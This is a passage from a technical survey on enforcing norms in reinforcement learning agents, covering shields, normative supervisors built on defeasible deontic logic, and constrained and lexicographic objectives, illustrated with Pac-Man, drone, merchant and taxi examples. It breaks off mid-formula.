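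The proofs that algorithms such as Q-learning eventually find the best policy still apply when a shield blocks actions, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, with fewer actions. For this to hold, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the way the shield replaces actions must not change over time.

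### Shields that weigh probabilities

The imaginary opponent can use any possible gust, however rare. In the grid, the program excludes 3A because two gusts in a row could drive the drone into a building, even though 3A is fairly safe if gusts are rare. In some environments no action rules out a violation completely, so the winning region is empty and there is no shield to build.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the opponent with probabilities. Their shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, the horizon, and blocks the actions that are too risky. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ over a horizon of $h$ steps as

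$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} Pr(s,a,s') \cdot P_{\min}(s',\,h-1)$$

Here $P_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the probability of a violation in the remaining $h-1$ steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from $s'$. The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold.

Suppose a gust diverts the drone one time in ten, and the drone is in 3A with a horizon of three steps. If it goes north, it reaches 3B with probability 0.9, and from there it can fly north out of danger. With probability 0.1 it lands in 4B, where its safest action is to go north again, with a 0.1 chance of a crash. The risk of going north is therefore $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

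If the drone goes east, it reaches 4A with probability 0.9 and 4B with probability 0.1. The risk from 4B is 0.1. North is the safest action from 4A too, but the drone still hits 5B with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches 4B, so the risk from 4A is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The risk of going east is therefore $0.9 \times 0.19 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.181$. A threshold of 0.05 allows north and blocks east. Neither action meets a threshold of 0.005, in which case Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the less risky one, north.

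The horizon matters as much as the threshold. With a horizon of one step, both actions in 3A have a risk of zero, and the shield is no better than the filter that looked only at the next move. With two steps, the risk of going east is 0.10. A very long horizon causes the opposite problem, because even a rare accident becomes almost certain if the agent runs long enough. Errors in the model also add up as the horizon grows. Jansen and colleagues chose ten steps.

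They also set their threshold differently, by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, it blocks east in 3A, because $\delta$ times east's risk is 0.0181 and the lowest risk is 0.01. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has a move. But if one action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, for any $\delta$ above zero. In 2A, north has no risk and east has a risk of 0.009, so the rule blocks east, which an absolute threshold of 0.05 would allow.

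### The early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a set order without hitting a wall or another moving robot, and in one version it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Each shield took at most two seconds to compute. Only unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and shielded agents tended to learn faster. An unshielded agent that received a large penalty for violations never reached the highest reward. On the larger grid, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for overridden ones found the best path.

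The second agent was a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block, using a deep Q-network. Its shield needed only one input, which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early with no rescued divers aboard. The agent scored about as well as before and broke neither rule. In the water tank, agents with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

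Jansen and colleagues tested their probabilistic shield on Pac-Man, with a rule against being caught by ghosts. Over 300 training games in each maze, they report:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
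| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, the agent rarely or never won, because a ten-step horizon is too short to stop ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

These results are a favourable test of shields as a way of imposing norms, because most of the rules also helped the agent with its task. The agent loses points when a ghost catches it or it hits a wall, so a shield that prevents this raises the score. A shield that enforced the vegan norm would probably lower the score.

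### The need for a model

Unlike a penalty, a shield requires knowledge of what an action could lead to. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the allowed actions depend on the state, blocking the right ones requires some information about which are forbidden where. Their argument is good for a designer who wants to prevent even the first violation, but weaker for one who trains in a simulator and can tolerate violations there.

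The model can be much smaller than the environment because it only has to include what is relevant to the rule. Jansen and colleagues left out which food pellets Pac-Man had eaten, which reduced the number of states for one maze from about $10^{50}$ to about $10^{12}$. The shield for the largest maze still took about six hours to compute.

Another way to save work is to compute the shield while the agent is running. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut off the other snake. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. But the time grows exponentially with the number of steps,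 and the program is not guaranteed to finish before the snake reaches the crossing.

Someone still has to write the model, and few people who train agents have the skills to do it. Pranger and Könighofer give this as one reason shields have seen little use. Their software generates the model automatically for a family of small grid games, but the user has to supply it for other environments. The software also has to list every state individually, so it can handle only small environments.

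Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built a shield that needs no written model. Before the agent acts, the shield explores a limited number of future states in the Atari emulator, the program that runs the games. They wrote 42 rules for 31 games, found that the best available agents broke most of the rules, and made the agents safer with the shield. But an emulator is a perfect model of its game, and nobody has a perfect model of a city street. Other researchers have tried to build shields without being given a model, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022).

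### The cost of caution

A shield computed against a worst-case opponent may block actions that are almost always harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues respond that their shield blocks nothing unnecessarily, given the abstraction. They prove that for any blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction in which taking that action would carry a real chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The proof is sound, but how many harmless actions the shield blocks still depends on how precise the abstraction is. A designer who knows little about the wind has to allow for gusts that never come, and the drone then avoids safe routes.

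Probabilistic shields allow more actions, and the designer can adjust them. Jansen and colleagues loosen the threshold when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again once progress resumes. Loosening it may help, because in the Snake experiments a shield that allowed a collision risk of only 1% led to slightly lower rewards in training than one that allowed 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a collision.

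This freedom weakens the shield's guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The rule allows a total risk of 10%. If the shield checks each step separately, it allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose the harmless action at every later step. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster.

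The shield could keep track of the risks the agent has already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that even a shield with a complete memory can't always keep the total risk within the limit without interfering with acceptable policies. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the rule allows a 50% chance of death. A policy satisfies the rule if it takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms, but not if it takes it in both. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in the first room, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, while allowing fatal actions in both rooms would let some policies break the rule.

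Heck and colleagues therefore offer several shields. The "optimistic" shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the room it didn't enter. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. The "pessimistic" shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the other room. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the agent no more freedom than a classical shield. They can also build a shield gradually from records of the agent's past choices, adding an action only if the total risk stays acceptable. This shield is safe and allows more freedom, though it may need a very large number of records.

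### Agents that depend on their shield

An agent that has never been able to break a rule may not have learned to follow it. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in Snake. They trained deep Q-learning agents with and without a shield for 270,000 steps, then had each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. They also trained agents with "informed" shields, which subtract 100 points for every blocked action, in the hope that the agent would learn from the penalties. For an agent with rewards that encouraged risky play, the numbers of wins were:

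| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (1% threshold) | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield (1% threshold) | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield (50% threshold) | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one did best and had the fewest collisions. Penalties for blocked actions helped the agents trained with a shield, but they still did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty comes some steps before the collision the action might cause, so the agent learns the danger less easily than it would from a crash.

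They recommend keeping the shield on after training. With it, all four agents won more than 900 games and none lost through a collision. However, the agent that had trained freely did about as well as the others once it had a shield. If training takes place in a simulator, the owner could leave the shield off until deployment and lose very little, and would have a better agent if the shield ever failed.

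## The case for a normative supervisor

A normative supervisor, like a shield, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, but it works out which actions are forbidden at each step instead of in advance. It does this by applying a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, to a list of norms and the current state. It needs a labelling function but no model of what could happen next.

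Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the supervisor in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They argue that when an agent learns a norm through penalties, nobody can tell from the trained agent why it follows the norm, and even a small change to the norm requires retraining. With a supervisor, people can read and edit the list of norms, and an edit takes effect at the agent's next step. When the supervisor overrides the agent, the prover can list the rules behind the correction. The agent also keeps what it has learned about its task, because the supervisor intervenes only when the agent would otherwise break a norm.

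Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues also wanted a logic made for norms. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), they argue that the temporal logic used for shields can't properly express an obligation that depends on the violation of another. Normative restraining bolts later avoided this problem by giving each norm its own formula.

### From the game to the logic

In Pac-Man, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the moves that the walls allow. A translator turns the norms into rules and this information into facts such as $pacman_{2,3}$, which means that Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3. The prover, SPINdle, then derives which moves are obligatory or forbidden. If a move is obligatory, the supervisor offers the agent only that move. Otherwise it removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining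 move with the highest Q-value. The agent has learned to play without any norms, so this is online compliance checking.

SPINdle uses defeasible deontic logic, which is "deontic" because it deals with obligations and "defeasible" because further information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three kinds of rule, which Neufeld illustrates with birds. A strict rule, such as "every sparrow is a bird", has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, such as "birds fly", holds unless something counts against it. A defeater can only block a conclusion. For example, it can stop the prover from concluding that a penguin flies, without proving that it doesn't. When two rules conflict, the designer can give one of them priority.

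The vegan norm needs three rules when Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5.

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| range | $pacman_{2,3},\ ghost_{2,5} \rightarrow_C inNorthRange$ | from these two cells, a move north could bring Pac-Man and the ghost together |
| vegan | $\Rightarrow_O \lnot eat$ | Pac-Man must not eat the ghost |
| north | $scared,\ inNorthRange,\ O(\lnot eat) \Rightarrow_O \lnot North$ | if the ghost is scared and within reach, and eating it is forbidden, so is moving north |

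The arrow $\rightarrow$ marks a strict rule and $\Rightarrow$ a defeasible one. The subscript $C$ marks a rule about facts and $O$ a rule about obligations. A rule with nothing to the left of its arrow always applies.

The prover first matches the two positions to "range" and derives that the ghost is within reach. Next it applies "vegan", which nothing opposes, and derives that eating the ghost is forbidden. All three conditions of "north" now hold, so moving north is forbidden too, and the supervisor deletes it. The ghost might move in another direction, but the designers chose to treat any move that could end in eating a ghost as if it did.

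"Vegan" is a defeasible rule so that designers can add exceptions later. In a 2022 variation, Pac-Man tries to be vegan, but once it has eaten a ghost it may eat any number of others. This exception requires one defeater, $violated \leadsto_O eat$, and a record of whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost.

To prove an obligation, the prover needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a higher-priority rule. Until Pac-Man eats a ghost, the defeater's condition fails, so the "vegan" rule holds. Afterwards the defeater applies and no rule outranks it, so the prover can no longer conclude that eating is forbidden. The "north" rule then lacks one of its conditions, and the supervisor keeps the move available.

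If the designer gave "vegan" priority over the defeater, or made it a strict rule, eating ghosts would always be forbidden. If the exception were a defeasible rule with priority over "vegan", Pac-Man would be obliged, not just allowed, to eat the next ghost. In 1,000 games with the defeater, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts and broke the vegan norm 55 times, so the other 42 were allowed by the exception.

Moving north counts as eating the ghost, and the "north" rule passes the prohibition in the opposite direction, from eating to moving. Passing norms down this way works for prohibitions but fails for some obligations. Neufeld imagines a version of the merchant's duty to negotiate in which both unloading and singing count as negotiating. If the obligation passed down to both, the merchant would have to unload and sing at once, but it can do only one thing at a time.

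Neufeld's 2024 version solves this by testing each action separately. It adds the action to the facts, uses the prover to derive what the action counts as, and counts the unmet obligations. Unloading and singing both pass, but fighting leaves one obligation unmet.

### The lesser evil

Sometimes the rules forbid every move. The 2021 supervisor then takes each move in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and reruns the prover to see how many rules apply and how many the assumption defeats:

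$$score = \#applied - \#defeated$$

It ignores rules whose conditions fail, and offers the agent the move or moves with the highest score.

Suppose Pac-Man is in an east–west corridor with a scared ghost in the next cell on each side. Ten rules have their conditions met. Two forbid eating the ghosts, and four establish which ghosts are within reach of which moves. Of the other four, one forbids going east, one forbids going west, and two forbid stopping, because either ghost could walk into Pac-Man. Going east defeats one rule and leaves nine, for a score of $9 - 1 = 8$, and going west also scores 8. Stopping defeats two rules and scores $8 - 2 = 6$. The supervisor therefore offers east and west, and the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value and eats the ghost there.

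The idea of preferring the option with the fewest conflicts comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas. It gives every rule the same weight, so a move that defeats two trivial rules ranks below one that defeats a single serious rule.

### The Pac-Man tests

The 2021 tests used the same maze as Noothigattu and colleagues, with 20 by 11 cells and 97 food pellets. The maximum score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues trained two agents with no norms. The "safe" agent couldn't tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and learned to avoid them all, while the "hungry" agent could tell them apart and learned to eat the scared ones. Each agent then played 100 games under each condition:

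| Agent | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | none | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| hungry | none | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| safe | vegan | 89% | 1193.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| hungry | vegan | 92% | 1211.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| hungry | vegetarian and "danger" | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

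The vegetarian norm here forbids eating only the blue ghost. The designers made it by deleting the rule about the orange one.

With the supervisor enforcing the vegan norm, the hungry agent stopped eating ghosts altogether, without further training. Its average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points its 1.7 ghosts a game had been worth, and it won about as often as before.

A larger test did not reproduce the earlier result of zero ghosts eaten. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues trained the hungry agent for longer and had it play 1,000 games under each condition. The vegan norm still reduced the number of ghosts eaten by more than 97%, from 1.74 a game to 0.043, or about one every 23 games. The average score fell from 1607.6 to 1209.86, somewhat more than the missing ghosts account for, but the share of games won hardly changed (90.9% without norms and 90.7% with the vegan norm).

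The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man had no permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues proved that in this game the vegan norm causes this in only two situations. In one, Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost blocking each way out. In the other, it is in a dead end and a ghost blocks the only way out. Almost all the recorded violations were of the first type.

### From violation reports to a new norm

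They could find these causes because the supervisor saves a time-stamped file whenever no permitted move exists, recording the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the moves available. A designer can use these reports to revise the norms.

In the 2021 vegetarian test, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues traced the risk to two situations. One is a dead end. In the other, Pac-Man and the blue ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost is not yet scared when Pac-Man chooses its move, so no rule forbids the move and the supervisor cannot recognise it as a violation in advance. Eating the pellet then scares the ghost, and Pac-Man eats the ghost.

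The reports showed four places in the maze where this could happen. The researchers added a norm against entering "danger", $\Rightarrow_O \lnot enter_{danger}$, with rules that define the term. For example, moving north counts as entering danger if it leads towards one of the four places while a ghost is near that place. With the new norm, the same agent ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

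One ghost in 100 games is too few to show that the norm worked. In the 1,000-game tests, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger norm. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay out of the dead end, which contains no food. They still recommend the norm as a safeguard in applications where even a rare violation matters. Adding the norm does support their claim about maintenance, since they found a possible fault in the reports and addressed it with a few readable rules, without changing the agent's policy.

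### Computing the verdicts in advance

Running a prover at every step takes time. In the vegan tests, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most, with rarely more than 50 rules. Scoring the moves when none was permitted took about 46 milliseconds. These delays don't matter in a game of Pac-Man, but running the prover at every step of a 2.5-million-step training run would add about 46 minutes.

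Many of these runs repeat earlier ones, because the prover always gives the same answer for the same facts and action. Neufeld's normative filter is a table of answers worked out in advance. A program lists every combination of the facts that appear in the norms, pairs each with every action, and records how many violations the prover finds. The agent can then look up the answer at each step. Like a shield, the filter is built before the agent starts, but it doesn't depend on how the environment might respond.

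Neufeld tested the filter in the travelling merchant game, using its verdicts to guide training. Building it took 484 milliseconds. The reported reduction in training time, 99.54% on average, leaves this out. The last column below includes it:

| Training games | With the prover (ms) | With the filter (ms) | With the filter, including building it (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 733 | 3 | 487 |
| 1,000 | 1,509 | 7 | 491 |
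| 3,000 | 4,542 | 21 | 505 |

By this count, the filter cuts the time by about a third over 500 games and by 89% over 3,000, and the saving grows with longer training.

However, the table doubles in size with each fact the norms mention. Twenty facts and five actions make about 5.2 million entries, which would take SPINdle more than an hour and a half at the speed it ran in Pac-Man. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations of facts that never occur. Changing the norms also requires rebuilding the table, though an agent that uses the table only for online compliance checking needs no retraining.

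### Agents that walk into dead ends

The main objection to online compliance checking is that the agent plans as if the norms didn't exist. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads to a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car there and makes it turn around, which wastes the journey. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had known about the private road from the start could have planned a route that avoided both violations.

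The supervisor checks only the current step, like the simple filter that let the drone fly to a place from which every move risked a crash. The danger norm is a handwritten restriction for four places in one maze, and a shield would compute the same kind of restriction by working backwards from the violations. Neufeld and colleagues concede that designers may not always be able to write such norms, and that a way to plan ahead to avoid violations would be desirable.

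In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent violations by also forbidding the vegan Pac-Man to enter cells with power pellets, since ghosts become scared, and can be eaten, only after it eats one. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them, even though a player can win without touching a power pellet. They give two reasons for the low win rate. The forbidden cells created new dead ends where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The agent's policy also didn't account for the norm, so it kept favouring routes through forbidden cells. When the supervisor removed such a move, the next best was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it.

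Pac-Man won no games when the whole region around each power pellet was off limits. No agent could have won under this rule, because these regions also contain food pellets that Pac-Man must eat to win.

The supervisor can also guide training, through norm-guided reinforcement learning. The car would then learn to avoid the private road as it learns its way around. According to Neufeld, compared with agents that had only online checking, agents that also trained this way reached fewer states in which a violation was inevitable and did their task much better.

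This answers the objection but gives up part of the original case. The agent's behaviour depends partly on learned values, which Neufeld admits are no more transparent than those of any other trained agent, and these values go out of date when the norms change. An owner who keeps the supervisor running can still enforce a new norm at once, but the agent will not plan for it until it is retrained. Online checking alone is therefore best suited to norms that change often and rarely leave the agent stuck.

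### Norms from several parties

All these versions assume that someone has already written one consistent set of norms, including the exceptions. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), drops this assumption. Its normative supervisor contains a separate model for each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, and combines their arguments about whether a norm applies.

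One of his examples is an autonomous taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model supplies the argument that the norm doesn't apply, because a taxi may stop to let customers in and out. The police model supplies the argument that this exception doesn't apply, because there is a parking space nearby.

The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi exception. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi has violated it. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can break the tie.

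In Neufeld's logic, a defeater and a priority could produce the same verdict. The advantage of Alcaraz's approach is that nobody has to merge the parties' views beforehand, and an investigator can see whose argument decided the case. Someone still has to write each model, so Alcaraz also developed a program that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour.

His supervisor works only during training. It evaluates the result of each action and sends the agent a violation signal, which takes priority over the task reward. After training, the owner can remove the parties' models, which may contain information a company wants to keep private. If the taxi later causes an accident, an investigator can reconnect the models and find out which norms applied at the time. In a taxi game on a 10 by 10 grid, the agent quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the highest possible reward.

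Alcaraz also lets people switch norms on and off after training. The agent's state includes a label marking each norm as in force, suspended or left for the supervisor to determine, and the agent trains with random settings of these labels. An owner can later change the agent's behaviour by changing a label, and the agent can plan for the change because it has trained with such settings. But the labels cover only the original norms, so adding a new one requires retraining the agent, which the 2021 supervisor was meant to avoid.

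## The case for constrained and ranked objectives

The merchant on the miniature map leaves the tree standing only if the penalty for felling it exceeds 103.14 points. This threshold depends on the task reward, so it changes when the task does. If wood sold for 200 points instead of 100, the penalty would have to exceed $50 + 200\gamma^6$, or 156.29. A merchant retrained with the old penalty of 110 would then fell the tree, even though the norm had not changed.

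The owner can avoid choosing a penalty size by keeping violations out of the reward. The agent then learns separately how much reward it collects and how often it breaks the norm. She can set a limit on violations and have the agent maximize reward within it, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. Or she can rank the two, putting compliance first, so that the agent compares policies by reward only when they comply equally well.

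### A limit on violations

In a constrained Markov decision process, every step has a cost as well as a reward. For a norm, the cost can be 1 when the agent commits a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of costs, and $d$ is the limit. If there are several norms, each can have its own cost and its own limit.

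Lagrangian methods solve this problem with a penalty that changes during training. The agent learns from its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, using an ordinary algorithm, and after each round of training the program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

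Here $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. Suppose that a merchant on a map with many trees may fell one tree per journey on average, and that $\eta$ is 10. Leaving out discounting, three updates might go like this:

| Update | $\lambda$ before | Trees felled per journey | Change | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
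| 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 × (4 − 1) = +30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 10 × (3 − 1) = +20 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.5 | 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5 | 45 |

The owner chose the limit of one tree, and the program is finding the price.

The multiplier changes only after the program has measured a violation, so it lags behind the agent's behaviour. Early in training it is too small, and the agent breaks the norm freely. Later it can grow too large and make the agent overcautious until it comes down. Belouadah and colleagues reduce these swings with a temporary extra penalty that applies only while the agent is over the limit. Its size depends on how sharply the expected cost responds to small changes in the policy. If the agent exceeds the limit by 2, the extra penalty might be 25 when the response is weak (0.2 on their measure) but only 1 when it is strong (1.0), because a large correction would then overshoot. They report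 faster recovery from violations on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks.

The limit applies to an average, which fits some norms badly. A limit of 0.1 trees per journey allows one tree in every ten journeys, but also ten trees in one journey out of a hundred. For a norm like "do not drive through a red light", the natural limit is zero. Belouadah and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

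### Whether a fixed penalty would do as well

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, that the right value for a fixed penalty may not exist. So although a Lagrangian method also uses a penalty, the owner may not be able to find the right value once and then keep it fixed.

In one example, the only choice is a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The task loss to minimize is $\cos x$, and the violation, $\sin x$, may not exceed a limit, say 0.5. Increasing $x$ lowers the loss and raises the violation, so the best permitted choice is $x = \pi/6$, where the violation is exactly 0.5 and the loss is 0.866.

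Replacing the limit with a penalty $c$ changes the problem to minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the violation is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where there is no violation but the loss is at its maximum. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. No value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$, because the penalised curve is concave and its lowest point is always at one end. A Lagrangian method did find $\pi/6$, but only with damping, because otherwise the multiplier oscillates and the method does not converge.

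Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties take longer to tune. In one experiment, they needed seven training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a network's parameters, whereas a constrained method can do this in one. In another, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the Lagrangian method's multiplier did. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. None of these experiments involved an agent that acts in an environment.

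Their last argument, about accountability, applies directly to norms. An owner who allows the merchant to fell a tree in at most 1% of its journeys has set a limit that anyone can check against the merchant's record. Raising it to 5% visibly relaxes the norm. By contrast, lowering the penalty on the miniature map from 110 to 100 looks like routine tuning, even though the merchant would then fell the tree every time.

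In reinforcement learning, the claim that there may be no penalty that works seems to conflict with a theorem. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), the constrained and penalized problems have the same best value when the multiplier is right. The duality gap is the difference between these two values.

The miniature map shows what the theorem does and doesn't provide. Felling the tree is worth 143.0 points to the merchant and leaving it 75.4, and because of discounting the felling counts as a cost of 0.656. Suppose the owner sets the limit at half of that, 0.328. The merchant's best policy is then to toss a coin and fell the tree half the time, for an average return of 109.2. In the penalized problem, a policy scores its return minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. With $\lambda$ at 103.14, the two pure policies score:

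- always felling: $143.0 - 103.14 \times (0.656 - 0.328) = 109.2$
- never felling: $75.4 - 103.14 \times (0 - 0.328) = 109.2$

Both equal the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero. But the fixed penalty does not give the right policy, because every mixture of the two policies scores the same and an agent trained with this penalty has no reason to toss a coin. With a slightly smaller penalty the agent always fells the tree, and with a slightly larger one it never does, a jump like the one in Ramirez and colleagues' example.

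Their example, by contrast, has a real gap between the best value of the penalized problem, 0.5, and the best permitted loss, 0.866. The gap exists because $x$ has to be a single number. If $x$ could be 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ the other half, the average violation and the average loss would both be 0.5, and the gap would disappear. An agent that acts repeatedly can mix its behaviour in this way. When a neural network represents the policy, the theorem holds only approximately, and only if the network is flexible enough. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a small example that the gap can also reopen if the designer knows only a range for the environment's transition probabilities.

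If the limit is zero, the merchant doesn't need to mix. Every penalty above 103.14 makes it leave the tree, just as every $c$ above 1 leads to $x = 0$. So the claim that no fixed penalty works applies to norms that tolerate some violation, not to absolute prohibitions. For prohibitions, the case for constraints rests on the work of finding the penalty and on accountability.

### Duties that no fixed weighting can teach

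Some obligations do require a mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to monitor two regions. For example, a guard robot might have to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at its base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The robot can do this perfectly by tossing a coin at every step, which gives it a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

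Suppose the designer rewards the robot with 1 point for each step at the base and $\lambda$ points for each step in a region. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can and spends only half its time in the two regions together, which is too little. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it enters one region and stays there forever. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the compliant one. Giving the regions different weights is worse, because the robot then never visits the one with the lower weight.

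Adjusting the weights during training does not produce a good final policy either, because when training stops the robot keeps only the behaviour that goes with the weights at that point. The sequence of behaviours during training does comply, however. While the robot stays in one region, the weight of the other rises until the robot moves there, so over time it spends the required share of its time in each.

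Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the multipliers after training. They add the multipliers to the agent's state and train it with many different values, so it learns what to do for each. Once deployed, the agent updates the multipliers based on how well it has met the requirements so far. They prove that such an agent meets every requirement in the long run, and that its average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible, where $B$ is the most by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. For the guard robot, $B$ is 2/3, so with a step size of 0.1, its average reward per step is at most 0.022 below the best possible 0.333.

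However, the guard can neglect a region for some time before the weights correct the neglect. An owner needs to know the current multipliers as well as the policy to predict what the guard will do next.

A constraint can also be a logical formula instead of a number. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot that reminds someone to take their medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. The reward encourages it to finish quickly, and separate formulas could express norms about how it does the work, such as that breakfast usually follows the shower. A formula can include a probability, such as at least a 50% chance that a robot reaches its goal without falling into a pit.

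Makarova and Abbas's algorithm improves a policy step by step, as standard methods do, but considers only policies that satisfy the formula. They prove that it converges to a local optimum, meaning the best policy among similar ones, though a very different compliant policy might get more reward. To check a formula, the algorithm must calculate probabilities over the whole environment. Like a shield, it therefore needs a model of the environment. It doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms.

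### Ranking the norm above the task

A strict ranking doesn't require weighing norm violations against task reward or setting a limit on violations. The agent compares actions by the norms first and uses the task only to choose between actions that are equally good for the norms. Neufeld applies this idea in norm-guided reinforcement learning, which puts the prover's penalties in a separate reward function. The agent learns one Q-function for the norms, $Q_N$, and another for the task, $Q_x$.

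To choose an action, it can use thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. This method caps the norm values at a threshold $C$, so that all values above the threshold count as equal:

$$CQ_N(s,a) = \min\big(Q_N(s,a),\ C\big)$$

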